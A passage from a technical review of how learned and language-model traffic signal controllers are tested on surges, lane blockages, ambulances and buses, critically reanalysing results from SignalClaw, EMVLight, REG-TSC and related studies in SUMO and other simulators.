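A surge packs many buses into a short period, while a dense timetable spreads them evenly. In the lighter of Lei and colleagues' two bus scenarios, two lines run at 180-second intervals for the whole simulation. If each line sends one bus per interval, that makes 40 buses an hour, or one every 90 seconds on average. A surge test could use the same 40 buses but send 24 of them in ten minutes, as might happen after a football match. Buses would then arrive every 25 seconds. With an 80-second signal cycle, the controller would have to handle about three buses per cycle instead of one, possibly from conflicting directions. Because the surge ends, the tester can also measure how long traffic takes to recover.

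The simplest way to simulate a surge in car traffic is to multiply all demand by one number. The SUMO manual from the Eclipse Foundation lists an option that does this by duplicating or discarding vehicles. But cars leaving a stadium come mostly from one direction and for a limited time, so a tester would need to multiply only the flows from that direction and set when the extra traffic starts and ends. Lei and colleagues' validation runs, which shift demand by 15%, test ordinary variation rather than this kind of surge.

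The size of the multiplier determines whether any controller could keep up. Wei and colleagues measure the load on their intersection by dividing the arriving flow by the flow that could pass if the light were always green. The sum of this ratio over the four phases is roughly the share of time that has to be green, and it is 0.56 at moderate demand and 0.93 at high demand. A 120-second cycle with four 3-second yellows is green 90% of the time, which is enough for the moderate load but not the high one.

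Starting from the moderate load, a tester might multiply the traffic from the west. The two east–west phases account for 0.31 of the 0.56 total. If the western approach is the busier one in both phases, doubling its traffic raises the total to 0.87, just under the 0.90 available. Tripling it raises the total to 1.18, so the queue grows under every controller and the test mainly shows how each one distributes unavoidable delay. If the tripled flow lasts ten minutes, the backlog needs (1.18 − 0.90) × 10 = 2.8 minutes of green. Ordinary traffic then leaves 34% of the time spare, so the queue takes about eight more minutes to clear.

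### Ways to block a lane

SUMO has no built-in way to simulate a crash or breakdown, so testers have tried several substitutes:

| Method | Effect on traffic | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the inflow | Fewer cars enter the street | Cars vanish instead of queueing |
| Lower the speed limit or capacity | Cars pass slowly | Nothing stands in the lane for drivers to go around |
| Hold a signal at red | Cars queue at the stop line | Cannot block the middle of a street |
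| Stop a passing vehicle | A queue forms behind it | The start depends on when a vehicle comes by |
| Insert a blocking vehicle | The lane closes at once | Any vehicle already there has to be moved |

Removing the inflow can make a blockage an easier test, since the intersection has fewer cars to serve. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) used two other approaches, stopping vehicles and reducing the number of available lanes.

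Nguyen and colleagues first tried to stage collisions by slowing vehicles at a chosen point, but the start time varied with the traffic, which made runs harder to compare. Another problem is that SUMO by default moves the rear vehicle to the next street immediately after a crash. The team switched to inserting special blocking vehicles, which close the lanes at an exact time and place.

Delay also depends heavily on how much of the street closes. Wei and colleagues compare a crash that blocks every lane of one approach with roadworks that block only some. With MaxPressure at moderate demand, average delay was 213 seconds for the crash and 29 seconds for the roadworks. Much of the delay in the crash case probably came from cars that could not get past at all, and no signal timing would have helped them.

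### How T-REX simulates an incident

T-REX, the framework that Nguyen and colleagues built on SUMO, also simulates how drivers respond to a blockage. To create one, it picks a street at random, with equal probability in an artificial grid and in proportion to the traffic each street carries in the Cologne and Ingolstadt networks. It then picks a random point along the street, leaving out 10 metres at each end to avoid simulator bugs, so a blockage never sits right at the stop line. It closes a random number of lanes, from one to all of them with equal probability. A two-lane street therefore closes completely in half of its incidents, and a single-lane street in all of them.

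The start time is random too, but at least 1,200 seconds before the end of the run. The duration follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.029, based on recorded incidents. Nguyen and colleagues give no unit, but if it is minutes, the mean is about 34 minutes and half of the blockages last less than 24. At the start time, T-REX inserts the blocking vehicles and moves any car in the way.

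Drivers can then learn about the incident from four sources: radio, roadside signs, the internet, and seeing the delay themselves. T-REX combines the probabilities as

P(aware) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × (1 − P₃) × (1 − P₄)

where each P is the chance of finding out from one source while driving along a street. If the chances are 10%, 20%, 30% and zero, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. News takes time to spread. The model assumes that 80% of drivers use online sources and that the first report appears after five minutes. By its formula, about 31% of drivers would have heard online after 15 minutes and 69% after 25. A five-minute blockage like the one in Lei and colleagues' test would be over before the first report.

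Only drivers who are aware of the incident consider another route. Their chance of taking one is

P(reroute) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = 2.5 × gain + 2.5 × avoided loss − 5

The gain measures how far the best routes now differ from the usual ones, and the avoided loss is the relative saving in travel cost. When both are 0.5, 8% of aware drivers change route, rising to half when both are 1. T-REX also varies how accurately drivers estimate travel time, with errors ranging from 1% for automated vehicles to 20% for distracted drivers.

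Drivers who stay on the street slow down as they approach. T-REX has them begin at the distance they would need to stop, which it takes from road design guidelines:

stopping distance = 0.278 × V × t + 0.039 × V² / a

In this formula, *V* is the speed in km/h, *t* is a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and *a* is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s². At 50 km/h, the reaction distance is 0.278 × 50 × 2.5 = 34.8 metres and the braking distance is 0.039 × 2,500 / 3.4 = 28.7 metres, or about 63 metres in total. At 30 km/h, the total is 31 metres. T-REX uses each car's actual speed, so cars in a slow queue react later than cars on a clear road.

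Within that distance, cars slow to about 8 km/h, which is a severe assumption. Covering the full 63 metres at that speed takes 29 seconds instead of 5. With SUMO's default car length, gap and following time, a lane moving at 8 km/h carries roughly 820 cars an hour, less than half of the 1,800 that Wei and colleagues assume for a lane with a constant green. A blockage in one lane can therefore halve the capacity of the open lanes.

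T-REX also changes how cars near the blockage choose lanes. It sets the weights for planning ahead, gaining speed and cooperating with other drivers to 1, and the weight for keeping right to 0. The first three weights are already 1 by default in SUMO, so the main effect is that cars stop drifting back to the right-hand lane.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data to set the parameters for drivers' awareness and response, so they inferred or assumed them. These parameters could affect their comparison of controllers, in which no learned method was best throughout. More rerouting would relieve the blocked street but send more traffic to other intersections. Repeating the test with no rerouting and with much more would show whether the ranking depends on the assumed amount.

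### Running the simulation

Using the same random seed for every controller does not guarantee identical traffic. If a driver changes route in only one run, the simulator may use an extra random number, which can alter later random choices. It is safer to generate the departures, routes and events beforehand and give every controller the same list. SUMO can also save the state of the network and of the random number generator, according to the manual that Ubuntu distributes. A tester can then start runs with and without the event from the same moment.

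A run begins with empty streets, so every controller looks good in the first minutes. T-REX uses a 100-second warm-up in each 3,600-second run. This is reasonable for the Cologne corridor, where an average trip took 76 seconds under fixed-time control. In the Ingolstadt region, the average was 295 seconds, so most cars would still be mid-trip when the warm-up ended. It is better to wait until the number of vehicles in the network levels off.

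The run must also last long enough for traffic to recover. T-REX leaves at least 1,200 seconds after a blockage starts, but the blockage may not end in that time. If its durations are in minutes, about a third of the blockages would still be in place when the simulation stopped. Lei and colleagues block a lane from second 600 to second 900 of a 3,600-second run, which leaves 45 minutes for recovery.

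Average delay can be misleading if it leaves out vehicles that never finish their trips. Suppose 2,900 cars finish with an average delay of 10 seconds and another 100 are still stuck after waiting 1,200 seconds each. The average is 10 seconds for finished trips but about 50 seconds for all 3,000 cars, so a controller that traps cars can score well if only finished trips count. The tester can either run the simulation without new traffic until the streets are empty, or include the delay of unfinished vehicles so far and report how many there are. That count should include cars waiting to enter the network, since a queue that reaches the edge of the network can keep new cars out.

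SUMO also moves ("teleports") stuck vehicles automatically. According to its documentation, a vehicle at the front of the line before an intersection counts as stuck if its speed stays below 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds. SUMO then takes it off the road and puts it back further along its route. The same applies to a car blocked only by a vehicle making a scheduled stop. If such a vehicle blocks a single-lane street for 30 minutes, about six cars could get past it, one every five minutes. The blocking vehicle itself stays, because time at a scheduled stop does not count as waiting. If the tester instead holds it in place by setting its speed to zero, SUMO may remove it after five minutes and end the blockage early.

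Testers can turn teleporting off, but a gridlock may then last for the rest of the run. In the mailing-list thread *Are the data contains "Teleporting Vehicle" Trust-able?*, a reply to a SUMO user suggests changing the time limit to see whether the results change much. It also offers a rule of thumb from a simulation of Berlin, which is not to worry if teleporting affects fewer than 1 in 250 vehicles. That would allow up to 11 teleported vehicles out of 3,000, and if a test has only 12 ambulances, most of them could be among those 11. Testers therefore need to count teleported ambulances separately. They also need to check the delay recorded for those ambulances, because SUMO's record of vehicle positions leaves out vehicles while they are teleporting.

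### Repeating the trips with ordinary cars

An ambulance may wait a long time because the controller handles it badly, or because its route crosses more intersections and busier turns than most. To distinguish these causes, the tester runs a matched control, repeating the simulation with ordinary cars in place of the ambulances and keeping the departure times, routes and all other traffic the same.

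A third run can separate the effect of the signals from that of the ambulance's special rights, which Bieker-Walz and colleagues designed so that users can switch them on and off. Here is an invented example with the same 12 trips:

| Vehicle | Controller receives ambulance data? | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | No | 80 s |
| Ambulance with special rights | No | 50 s |
| Ambulance with special rights | Yes | 15 s |

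The special rights save 30 seconds and the controller's response saves another 35. Without the middle run, the tester might credit the controller with all 65 seconds. Comparing the delay of all other vehicles in the last two runs shows how much delay the response adds for them.

Lei and colleagues' results show why it is useful to run ordinary cars on the same trips as the ambulances. With an ambulance every 300 seconds, ambulances under the DQN waited about seven times as long as the average vehicle. Under fixed-time control they waited 385 seconds, about eight times the average. Both controllers are event-blind, so the ambulances may have waited longer because of longer routes or their vehicle settings. Without ordinary cars for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the controllers.

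The same method works for other events. A blockage run needs a matching run with the lane open, and a surge run needs one without the extra vehicles.

### Detectors that miss things or report late

To simulate a detector's lag, the tester gives the controller data from several seconds earlier. An ambulance detected at 200 metres and travelling at 50 km/h reaches the stop line in about 14 seconds, so a 10-second lag leaves the controller only about 4 seconds to respond. After 3 seconds of yellow, there is barely time for one car to move.

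A detector can miss an ambulance briefly or for its whole trip. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing the ambulance in each second, it will almost certainly notice it within a few seconds, so the test is hardly more difficult. If it instead misses 10% of ambulances for their whole trip, and the delay is 15 seconds for detected ambulances and 79 for missed ones, the mean delay rises from 15 to 21.4 seconds. One false alarm per hour at each of 16 intersections would cause 16 unnecessary preemptions, more than the 12 real ambulances in the earlier example.

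Blockages are harder to detect than ambulances. Lei and colleagues' detector reports one after a vehicle has stood still for 120 seconds, so their controller can respond for only the last 180 seconds of a 300-second blockage. To exclude ordinary queues, the detector ignores vehicles within 50 metres of a red light, so it may take longer to detect a breakdown there. It also relies on SUMO's waiting time, which does not increase during scheduled stops, so it may miss a blockage simulated with one. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their language model a description of the incident's time, place and type, which they suggest cameras or drivers' reports could supply.

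Errors in ordinary vehicle counts can also hide an event. In some systems, the controller receives data only from vehicles that report their position. If 30% of cars do so, a queue of ten appears as three on average, and a queue of five has a 17% chance of not appearing at all. When a detector fails completely, a common remedy is to estimate the missing values. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) points out that this does not solve the problem of demand surges. If the estimate comes from typical traffic at that hour, for example, the controller receives normal counts while the queue keeps growing.

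## Experiments with one kind of priority vehicle: ambulances and buses

Most experiments with priority vehicles inject only ambulances. In their headline results, the learned controller cuts ambulance waiting or travel time by between 38% and 85%. The size of the cut depends heavily on whether the controllers it is compared with had any information about the ambulance. Lei and colleagues compared SignalClaw, which they published in April 2026, with some controllers that had this information and others that didn't.

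### How SignalClaw finds its rules

SignalClaw searches for each rule over 30 generations. In each generation, the language model receives the best rule so far, its simulation results and a short instruction in plain English, and writes eight candidates. The instruction depends on the traffic measurements. For example, if queues are longer than in three-quarters of the earlier results, the model has to focus on queues. After three generations without progress, it has to try a different kind of formula. A checking program rejects code that uses anything outside a short list of variables and operations. SignalClaw runs the remaining candidates in SUMO and always carries the best rule so far into the next generation.

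Each kind of event has its own rule. To develop the ambulance rule, Lei and colleagues kept the rules for all other situations fixed and ran the whole system on two ambulance scenarios. They report that an event rule developed on its own learns to manage all traffic, then fails badly when it controls the signal only during events.

The search took about six hours and 480 simulations. It raised the ambulance rule's score from 3.15 to 3.92, which they report as a 24.4% improvement. The percentage means little, because the score includes an arbitrary constant. With 10 added to both scores, the same gain would be 5.9%. They also ran each search only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between searches.

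The finished rule is short enough to check by hand. When an ambulance is within 200 metres, each lane in the phase it needs scores 10 × (200 − distance in metres). Each lane in the other phases scores twice its number of waiting vehicles. All phases also lose a few points for traffic on the streets ahead. At 190 metres the ambulance's phase scores 100 per lane, so another phase with as many lanes would need about 50 vehicles waiting in each to match it. The ambulances travel at 20 metres per second, so within half a second of detection their phase outscores one with almost any queue.

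### Ambulances every five minutes and every two minutes

An ambulance enters the 16-intersection grid every 300 seconds in scenario E1 (12 in the one-hour run) and every 120 seconds in E2 (30 in all). The table gives mean waits in seconds over five seeds. PI-Light is one of the older search methods and is limited to one-line arithmetic formulas. Lei and colleagues developed both PI-Light and the DQN on routine traffic.

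| Controller | E1, average delay | E1, emergency delay | E2, average delay | E2, emergency delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-Light | 9.8 | 55.2 | 10.5 | 78.5 |
| DQN | 11.3 | 78.5 | 12.1 | 95.3 |
| SignalClaw | 11.5 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| MaxPressure | 14.2 | 42.3 | 15.1 | 72.3 |
| Fixed-time | 48.5 | 385.2 | 50.2 | 425.8 |

The controllers rank differently on average delay and emergency delay. PI-Light has the lowest average delay in both scenarios, but on E1 ambulances wait almost four times as long under PI-Light as under SignalClaw. MaxPressure is fourth on average delay and second on emergency delay.

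Compared with MaxPressure, SignalClaw cuts emergency delay by 65% on E1 and by 85% on E2. The cut is larger on E2 mostly because ambulances under MaxPressure waited 30 seconds longer there than on E1. Under SignalClaw, they waited 3.5 seconds less. If MaxPressure's delay had stayed at its E1 level of 42.3 seconds, the cut on E2 would have been 74%.

The ambulances in E2 take different random routes, and MaxPressure may have got worse because these include more turns that it serves slowly. The number of ambulances does not easily explain the change, because MaxPressure never preempts and so has no preemptions to recover from, and 18 extra vehicles hardly change the traffic. Its average delay rose by less than a second. To isolate the effect of frequency, a tester could repeat E1's 12 trips exactly and add 18 more ambulances.

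### Why ambulances wait so long without detection

Like the DQN and fixed-time control, MaxPressure and PI-Light kept ambulances waiting much longer than the average vehicle. On E1 the wait was 3 times as long under MaxPressure and 5.6 times as long under PI-Light. In their appendix, Lei and colleagues state that the ambulances had random origins and destinations, but they do not explain the longer waits.

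The random routes may be part of the reason. Ordinary traffic on this kind of grid is heaviest on the main roads, but random routes would send more of the ambulances along quiet streets and through minor turns. A controller that serves long queues first keeps vehicles on those routes waiting. An ordinary car on the same trip would then wait just as long, and part of SignalClaw's advantage over MaxPressure would come from the routes themselves.

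Under fixed-time control, many ambulances must have waited through several signal cycles, because long routes alone cannot account for the delay. A shortest route across a 4×4 grid passes at most seven intersections. Suppose the ambulance needs a turning phase at each one, with 5 seconds of green in an 80-second cycle. If it always gets through on the first green, its average wait is 75² / (2 × 80) = 35 seconds per intersection, or about 246 seconds in total. The actual mean was 385 seconds. The ambulances may have been stuck behind turning cars that a 5-second green could not clear.

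### Simple preemption as the fairer comparison

SignalClaw has two advantages in the table's comparison. It alone receives data about ambulances, and its ambulance rule comes from a search on E1 and E2 themselves. The second advantage is probably minor, because the rule has too few numbers to adapt much to particular routes, and emergency delay stayed low, at 18.5 seconds, in a mixed scenario that the search had not used.

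To isolate the benefit of detecting ambulances, Lei and colleagues gave MaxPressure the same detector and one hand-written rule, which switches to an ambulance's phase as soon as the detector reports it. With this preemption rule, ambulances waited 0.8 seconds on E1 and 0.5 seconds on E2, compared with 14.7 and 11.2 under SignalClaw. Average delay was higher, at 14.8 and 17.2 seconds, compared with 11.5 and 12.3 under SignalClaw. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement in ambulance delay comes from detecting the ambulance, but they credit the evolved rules with avoiding the extra delay to other traffic.

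Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the weight given to ambulances. Lei and colleagues do not calculate a break-even weight, but the formula g / (g + h) gives one from their figures. For emergency delay it is 3.3 / (3.3 + 13.9) = 0.19 on E1 and 4.9 / (4.9 + 10.7) = 0.31 on E2. Simple preemption scores better above those weights. The same formula also gives the point at which SignalClaw overtakes PI-Light:

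| Weight on emergency delay, E1 | Weight on emergency delay, E2 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Below 3% | PI-Light |
| 4% to 19% | 3% to 31% | SignalClaw |
| Above 19% | Above 31% | Simple preemption |

A plain average over all vehicles would give ambulances well under 1% of the weight, so PI-Light would score best. The weights used in SignalClaw's search favour simple preemption. Excluding queue length, about 70% of the weight is on emergency delay, though this share is approximate because the delays are rescaled.

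Even the upper limits of 19% and 31% are generous to SignalClaw, because when no ambulance is near, it runs an evolved rule that handles ordinary traffic better than the other system's MaxPressure. Without preemption, MaxPressure averages 14.2 seconds on E1 and 15.1 on E2. Preemption added only 0.6 and 2.1 seconds to these averages, so most of SignalClaw's 3.3- and 4.9-second lead is unrelated to ambulances.

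SignalClaw does not test the evolved rule for ordinary traffic combined with simple preemption. If preemption added the same 0.6 seconds on E1 and 2.1 on E2 to that rule's average delay, the totals would be about 12.1 and 14.4 seconds. The break-even weights would fall to 4% and 16%, and on E1 there would be almost no weight at which SignalClaw's own ambulance rule was the best choice.

It is also unclear why ambulances wait 14 seconds longer under SignalClaw than under simple preemption. Lei and colleagues suggest that the evolved rule takes surrounding traffic into account, but in their printed formula that traffic matters only in the first few metres after detection. Beyond that, the rule amounts to immediate preemption. The cause may be timing. If the hand-written preemption rule can interrupt a phase at any second but the evolved rule has to wait for the next decision or a minimum green,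 ambulances under the evolved rule would lose a few seconds at every intersection. The gap would then come from how the two rules connect to the signal, and changing the settings might remove it.

### Bus priority

Lei and colleagues also tested SignalClaw with buses that run in their own lanes and stop at every intersection. Scenario B1 has 40 buses in the hour and B2 has 120. The table gives person-delay beside average delay:

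| Controller | B1, average delay | B1, person-delay | B2, average delay | B2, person-delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-Light | 9.5 | 42.3 | 10.8 | 48.7 |
| DQN | 10.8 | 65.4 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| SignalClaw | 10.9 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| MaxPressure | 13.5 | 38.7 | 14.8 | 45.2 |
| Fixed-time | 47.8 | 520.3 | 51.3 | 485.6 |

SignalClaw's person-delay is 75% lower than MaxPressure's in both scenarios, and its average delay is slightly lower. Taken at face value, this result is better than the one for ambulances because bus priority adds little delay for other traffic, but there are two reasons to be careful with it.

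The first problem is that the bus rule Lei and colleagues print does not match their description of it. They describe it as holding the green for approaching buses, and the search had access to the number of buses and their accumulated delay, but the printed formula uses neither. It scores each lane by four times the number of waiting vehicles, plus a term for how densely they are packed, minus a similar term for the street ahead. The rule takes over when a bus approaches, but it then counts a waiting bus the same as a waiting car. It is hard to see how this could cut bus delay so sharply.

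The delays are also hard to reconcile with one another. Average delay and person-delay weight the same car and bus waits differently, so the two figures together determine how long the buses waited, once the number of cars is known. With an invented figure of 3,000 cars, the results for B1 imply that buses waited about 5 seconds under SignalClaw, 140 seconds under MaxPressure and 40 minutes under fixed-time control. The last wait is implausibly long for a one-hour run in which buses had their own lanes. Whatever the number of cars, the two averages are consistent only if buses under fixed-time control waited at least 18 minutes each. Either many buses got stuck, or the reported figure is not a mean over all travellers.

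The bus scenarios also lack a test like the one with simple preemption. A comparison with MaxPressure using occupancy weights, or with a hand-written rule that extends the green by a few seconds for an approaching bus, would show whether a search is needed to find a good bus rule. With 120 buses an hour, such a test would measure everyday priority more than the handling of rare events. If each bus spends five minutes in the network, ten are present on average, so the bus rule would be in control at many of the 16 intersections much of the time.

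### EMVLight: clearing the street ahead

*EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses a harder comparison, in which every baseline controller can preempt signals. Each baseline extends the green at each intersection on the emergency vehicle's route, a method known as a green wave. It combines the green wave with one of five ordinary controllers, including fixed-time control and MaxPressure, and with a route that is either fixed at the start or recalculated every 50 seconds.

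EMVLight uses reinforcement learning to control the signals and chooses the emergency vehicle's route at the same time. The intersection that the vehicle is approaching gives it a green light, and the next one along the route is trained to clear the street before the vehicle arrives. The remaining intersections handle ordinary traffic. These three types of intersection have different rewards, and an intersection changes type as the vehicle moves.

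Each run includes one emergency vehicle. On an artificial grid of 25 intersections, it sets out halfway through a 20-minute run, when the streets are already busy. Over five runs in each of four traffic patterns, EMVLight's emergency travel time was 8% to 14% shorter than that of the best competing method. On two networks with real street layouts, it was 39% shorter in Hangzhou (195 seconds compared with 320) and 42% shorter in Manhattan (293 compared with 501). EMVLight also had the lowest average travel time over all completed trips on each of these networks.

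Because EMVLight also chooses the route, its signal control might not explain all of its advantage. In Hangzhou, its route was longer than those of the two rivals that Su and colleagues mapped, yet it was still the fastest. When they switched off the part that empties the street ahead, travel time rose from 195 to 312 seconds, almost the level of the best rival, although the route stayed much the same. Clearing the street in advance therefore accounted for most of the advantage in that network. An immediate green at the stop line, as in SignalClaw's tests, came too late to have the same effect.

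The result depends on whether cars can pull aside for the ambulance. In a second version of the artificial grid, some streets have 20% extra room, so cars can clear a lane if the street is not too full. EMVLight's emergency travel time fell by 29 to 45 seconds, compared with an average of about 12 seconds for the other methods, because it had emptied those streets enough for the lane to form. On streets where cars cannot pull aside, a tester should expect the smaller gains of the first grid.

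### A controller with an adjustable level of priority

In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, Su, Deng and Sun (2026) trained a controller on 5,000 recorded simulations of emergency trips, without any trial and error. Most of the trips used a simple rule that gives the ambulance an immediate green. The rest used randomly chosen phases or the same rule with random errors added. From these recordings, a Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts the next action in a sequence, learned which phases tended to precede high and low total rewards. In use, the operator sets a target reward. A high target strongly favours the ambulance, while a low one protects other traffic.

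On a 4×4 grid with one ambulance per trip, mean emergency travel time was 88.6 seconds over 100 trips. That is 38% less than the 142.3 seconds under fixed-time control with preemption, which is the headline comparison. It is 7% less than the 95.2 seconds under the best controller trained by trial and error with the same reward.

These travel times include unavoidable driving time. Su and colleagues put that at 120 seconds, for a mean route of six 300-metre blocks, which cannot be right if the measured mean travel time is 88.6 seconds. They drew each trip at random from all pairs of intersections at least two blocks apart. Counting those pairs gives a mean of 3.1 blocks, or 62 seconds at the speed in their model. The Decision Transformer's ambulances therefore lost about 27 seconds to signals and traffic, compared with 81 under fixed-time preemption. This is a 67% cut in delay but a 38% cut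 in travel time, so the study's travel-time percentages are not comparable with those based on waiting time, such as SignalClaw's.

Adjusting the target directly shows the trade-off between ambulances and other drivers. Lowering it from its highest to its lowest setting raised emergency travel time from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds and cut the delay to other vehicles from 16.8 to 5.4 seconds each. By the break-even formula, the strongest priority scores better than the weakest when emergency travel time has more than 11.4 / (11.4 + 65.8) = 15% of the weight. That is close to the 19% in SignalClaw's E1, although the two studies differ in almost every other respect.

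The simulator probably understates how much priority delays other traffic. It models traffic as a flow and adds the ambulance as a single point, which moves more slowly on crowded streets and stops at red lights. Phases change instantly, with no yellow, so switching to green early loses no time. Su and colleagues checked the simulator by ranking four controllers in it and in SUMO, and found close agreement. However, two rankings of four controllers would match perfectly by chance once in 24 times, and the Decision Transformer was not one of the four.

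### Language models that choose the phase

*Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* presents REG-TSC, a system in which a language model picks each phase while the signal is running. When an emergency vehicle is at an intersection or due to pass it, the model receives advice from a library of past emergencies and reasons through three steps: the current situation, the likely effect of each phase, and the choice. Otherwise it answers more quickly. A decision takes about four seconds. An ambulance travelling at 17.4 metres per second, the speed in the system's sample prompt, covers 71 metres in that time.

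The same paper describes an earlier system, VLMLight, in which several language-model agents assess the phases, give priority to emergency vehicles and check that the decision follows the rules. The paper treats VLMLight as a method for emergencies only and does not include it in the experiments.

In REG-TSC's tests, six emergency vehicles travel through networks in Jinan, Hangzhou and the Yizhuang district of Beijing during a 30-minute run, in light or heavy traffic. The table gives the emergency vehicles' mean wait in seconds. GPT-4o Mini used the same emergency framework as REG-TSC. The last column shows the best of six reinforcement learning controllers, none of which gives emergency vehicles special treatment.

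| Network and traffic | REG-TSC | REG-TSC without emergency reasoning | GPT-4o Mini | Best reinforcement learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, light | 11.8 | 29.5 | 103.3 | 132.3 |
| Jinan, heavy | 54.5 | 63.2 | 172.5 | 154.7 |
| Hangzhou, light | 28.8 | 110.8 | 81.3 | 112.0 |
| Hangzhou, heavy | 129.7 | 149.8 | 111.2 | 129.2 |
| Yizhuang, light | 127.5 | 146.2 | 218.3 | 118.0 |
| Yizhuang, heavy | 132.2 | 180.8 | 264.7 | 224.2 |

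REG-TSC's headline result is an 83% average cut in waiting time for emergency vehicles. That average includes comparisons with some very weak controllers, under which the mean wait for all vehicles was over 700 seconds in a 1,800-second run. Compared with the best reinforcement learning controller in each network, REG-TSC's effect on emergency vehicle waiting time ranges from a 91% cut to an 8% increase. It does not have the shortest emergency vehicle wait in Hangzhou's heavy traffic or Yizhuang's light traffic.

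Comparing the two versions of REG-TSC is more informative, because only one uses emergency reasoning. Without it, emergency vehicles waited 86% longer on average across the six tests. Two tests account for most of that average. In the other four, waits rose by 15% to 37%, and the total wait over all six tests rose by 40%.

Even those differences may be mostly chance. Nearly all the reported waits are whole numbers of seconds divided by six, as expected from a single run with six vehicles, and the paper gives no standard deviations. In Jinan's light traffic, the two versions differ by 106 seconds in total, which one or two ambulances missing a green could explain. A further test with 20 emergency vehicles in Jinan gives somewhat firmer support. The median travel time was about 180 seconds with REG-TSC and 260 with GPT-4o Mini.

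The four systems used different event rates and rivals, which makes their headline figures a poor guide to which one is best:

| System | Emergency vehicles per run | Headline cut | Cut against a strong rival with emergency data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignalClaw | 12 or 30 in 60 minutes | 65–85%, waiting | None: simple preemption had shorter waits |
| EMVLight | 1 | Up to 43%, travel time | 8–42% |
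| Decision Transformer | 1 | 38%, travel time | 7% |
| REG-TSC | 6 in 30 minutes | 83%, waiting | From an 89% cut to a 17% increase |

EMVLight has the strongest evidence that its advantage comes from its signal control and not just from detection. It outperformed rival controllers that could preempt signals, and did so on all three networks. The experiments included repeated runs and a test of which part of the system produced the advantage.

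### What an early green costs other drivers

Estimates of how much preemption delays other traffic vary widely between studies. In SignalClaw's E1, adding simple preemption for 12 ambulances raised MaxPressure's average delay by 0.6 seconds, which is less than the variation between seeds. In E2, with 30 ambulances, the increase was 2.1 seconds. The increase per ambulance was about 40% larger in E2, perhaps because signals had less time to recover between calls, but differences this small could also be noise.

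Su and colleagues found that a green wave for a single emergency vehicle under fixed-time control raised the average travel time on the artificial grid by 24 to 36 seconds. In Manhattan, it added 167 seconds to an average trip of about 27 minutes. One reason for these delays may be that a fixed-time signal returns to the same plan afterwards and may need a long time to clear the queues that preemption has created, whereas MaxPressure gives those queues extra green time. The Manhattan streets were also badly congested before the emergency vehicle set out, which left little spare green time for recovery.

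The REG-TSC results don't give a usable estimate of how much emergency priority delays other traffic. The version with emergency reasoning had a shorter average wait across all vehicles in all six tests, by 67 seconds in Yizhuang's heavy traffic. Giving way to six vehicles out of 8,000 could hardly save the others more than a minute each, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, or the runs varied a great deal.

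## Experiments with surges and blockages: does training on disruptions help?

Surges and blockages change the queue counts, so even an event-blind controller might learn to handle them by training in simulations that include them. A 2019 study of one intersection concluded that controllers need this training. A larger study in 2025 found that controllers trained in ordinary traffic often did better during incidents than those trained on incidents.

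### Rehearsing one surge and one blockage

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo trained a type of DQN at a single four-way intersection in the commercial simulator AIMSUN. The simulated traffic follows detector counts from a real intersection between 7 and 11 on a weekday morning. Every 10 seconds, the controller picks a phase based on the longest queue in each phase and the time since each phase was last green. Each experiment runs for up to 80 training episodes of four simulated hours. They repeated each experiment ten times.

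The experiments included two surges, simulated as if a concert or match were held just north of the intersection. Before the event, northbound traffic doubles for two hours. Afterwards, traffic from the north rises to 2.5 times its usual level for two hours. The experiments also included two blockages on the eastern approach. One closes 50 metres of the left-hand lanes for two hours and slows the cars that pass. The other represents a complete road block by removing all traffic from the east for two hours.

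Rodrigues and Azevedo tested controllers trained in ordinary traffic on the after-event surge and the 50-metre blockage. On average, these controllers did much worse than controllers trained on the disruption, and their results varied widely. In the worst blockage runs, total travel time almost tripled. They concluded that controllers must be trained on surges, incidents and sensor failures to be robust to them.

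However, the exposed controllers were tested on the same surge or blockage they had trained on, at the same hour and on the same approach. Only the random details of the traffic changed from run to run. The experiment is good evidence that training on a known event helps a controller handle that event, but it doesn't show whether a controller trained on one blockage can handle another.

Training on a disruption can also be quick. Rodrigues and Azevedo trained a controller for 40 episodes in ordinary traffic and then switched it to the after-event surge. Within a couple of episodes, it did as well as controllers that had trained only on the surge. A city could use this method to prepare for scheduled stadium events, but it can't prepare for a particular crash this way because crashes aren't scheduled.

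Controllers sometimes performed poorly even on disruptions they had been trained on. In one test, each lane's sensor failed about 16% of the time and reported an empty lane. A controller trained with these failures had a mean travel time of 315 seconds, compared with 202 when all sensors worked. Training with the same failures but adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the mean to 222 seconds.

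### How the choice of event changes the result

Rodrigues and Azevedo also compared their learned controllers with fixed-time and actuated control, this time training the learned controllers on each scenario before the test. One learned controller chooses the next phase freely. The other keeps the phases in order and can lengthen or shorten one green by 5 seconds per cycle. The table gives mean travel time in seconds over the last ten training episodes.

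| Scenario | Fixed-time | Actuated | Learned, adjusts green times | Learned, chooses phases | Advantage of choosing phases over actuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 341 | 300 | 332 | 202 | 98 |
| Demand 30% lower | 220 | 171 | 280 | 168 | 3 |
| Before event | 380 | 304 | 380 | 238 | 67 |
| After event | 414 | 319 | 459 | 306 | 13 |
| Traffic from the east removed | 311 | 227 | 343 | 197 | 31 |
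| 50 m of lanes blocked | 402 | 324 | 359 | 258 | 66 |

The controller that chooses phases is fastest in all six scenarios, so it would rank first however the scenarios were weighted. But its advantage over actuated control depends heavily on the scenario. The advantage averages 46 seconds across all six, and 8 seconds across just the low-demand and after-event scenarios.

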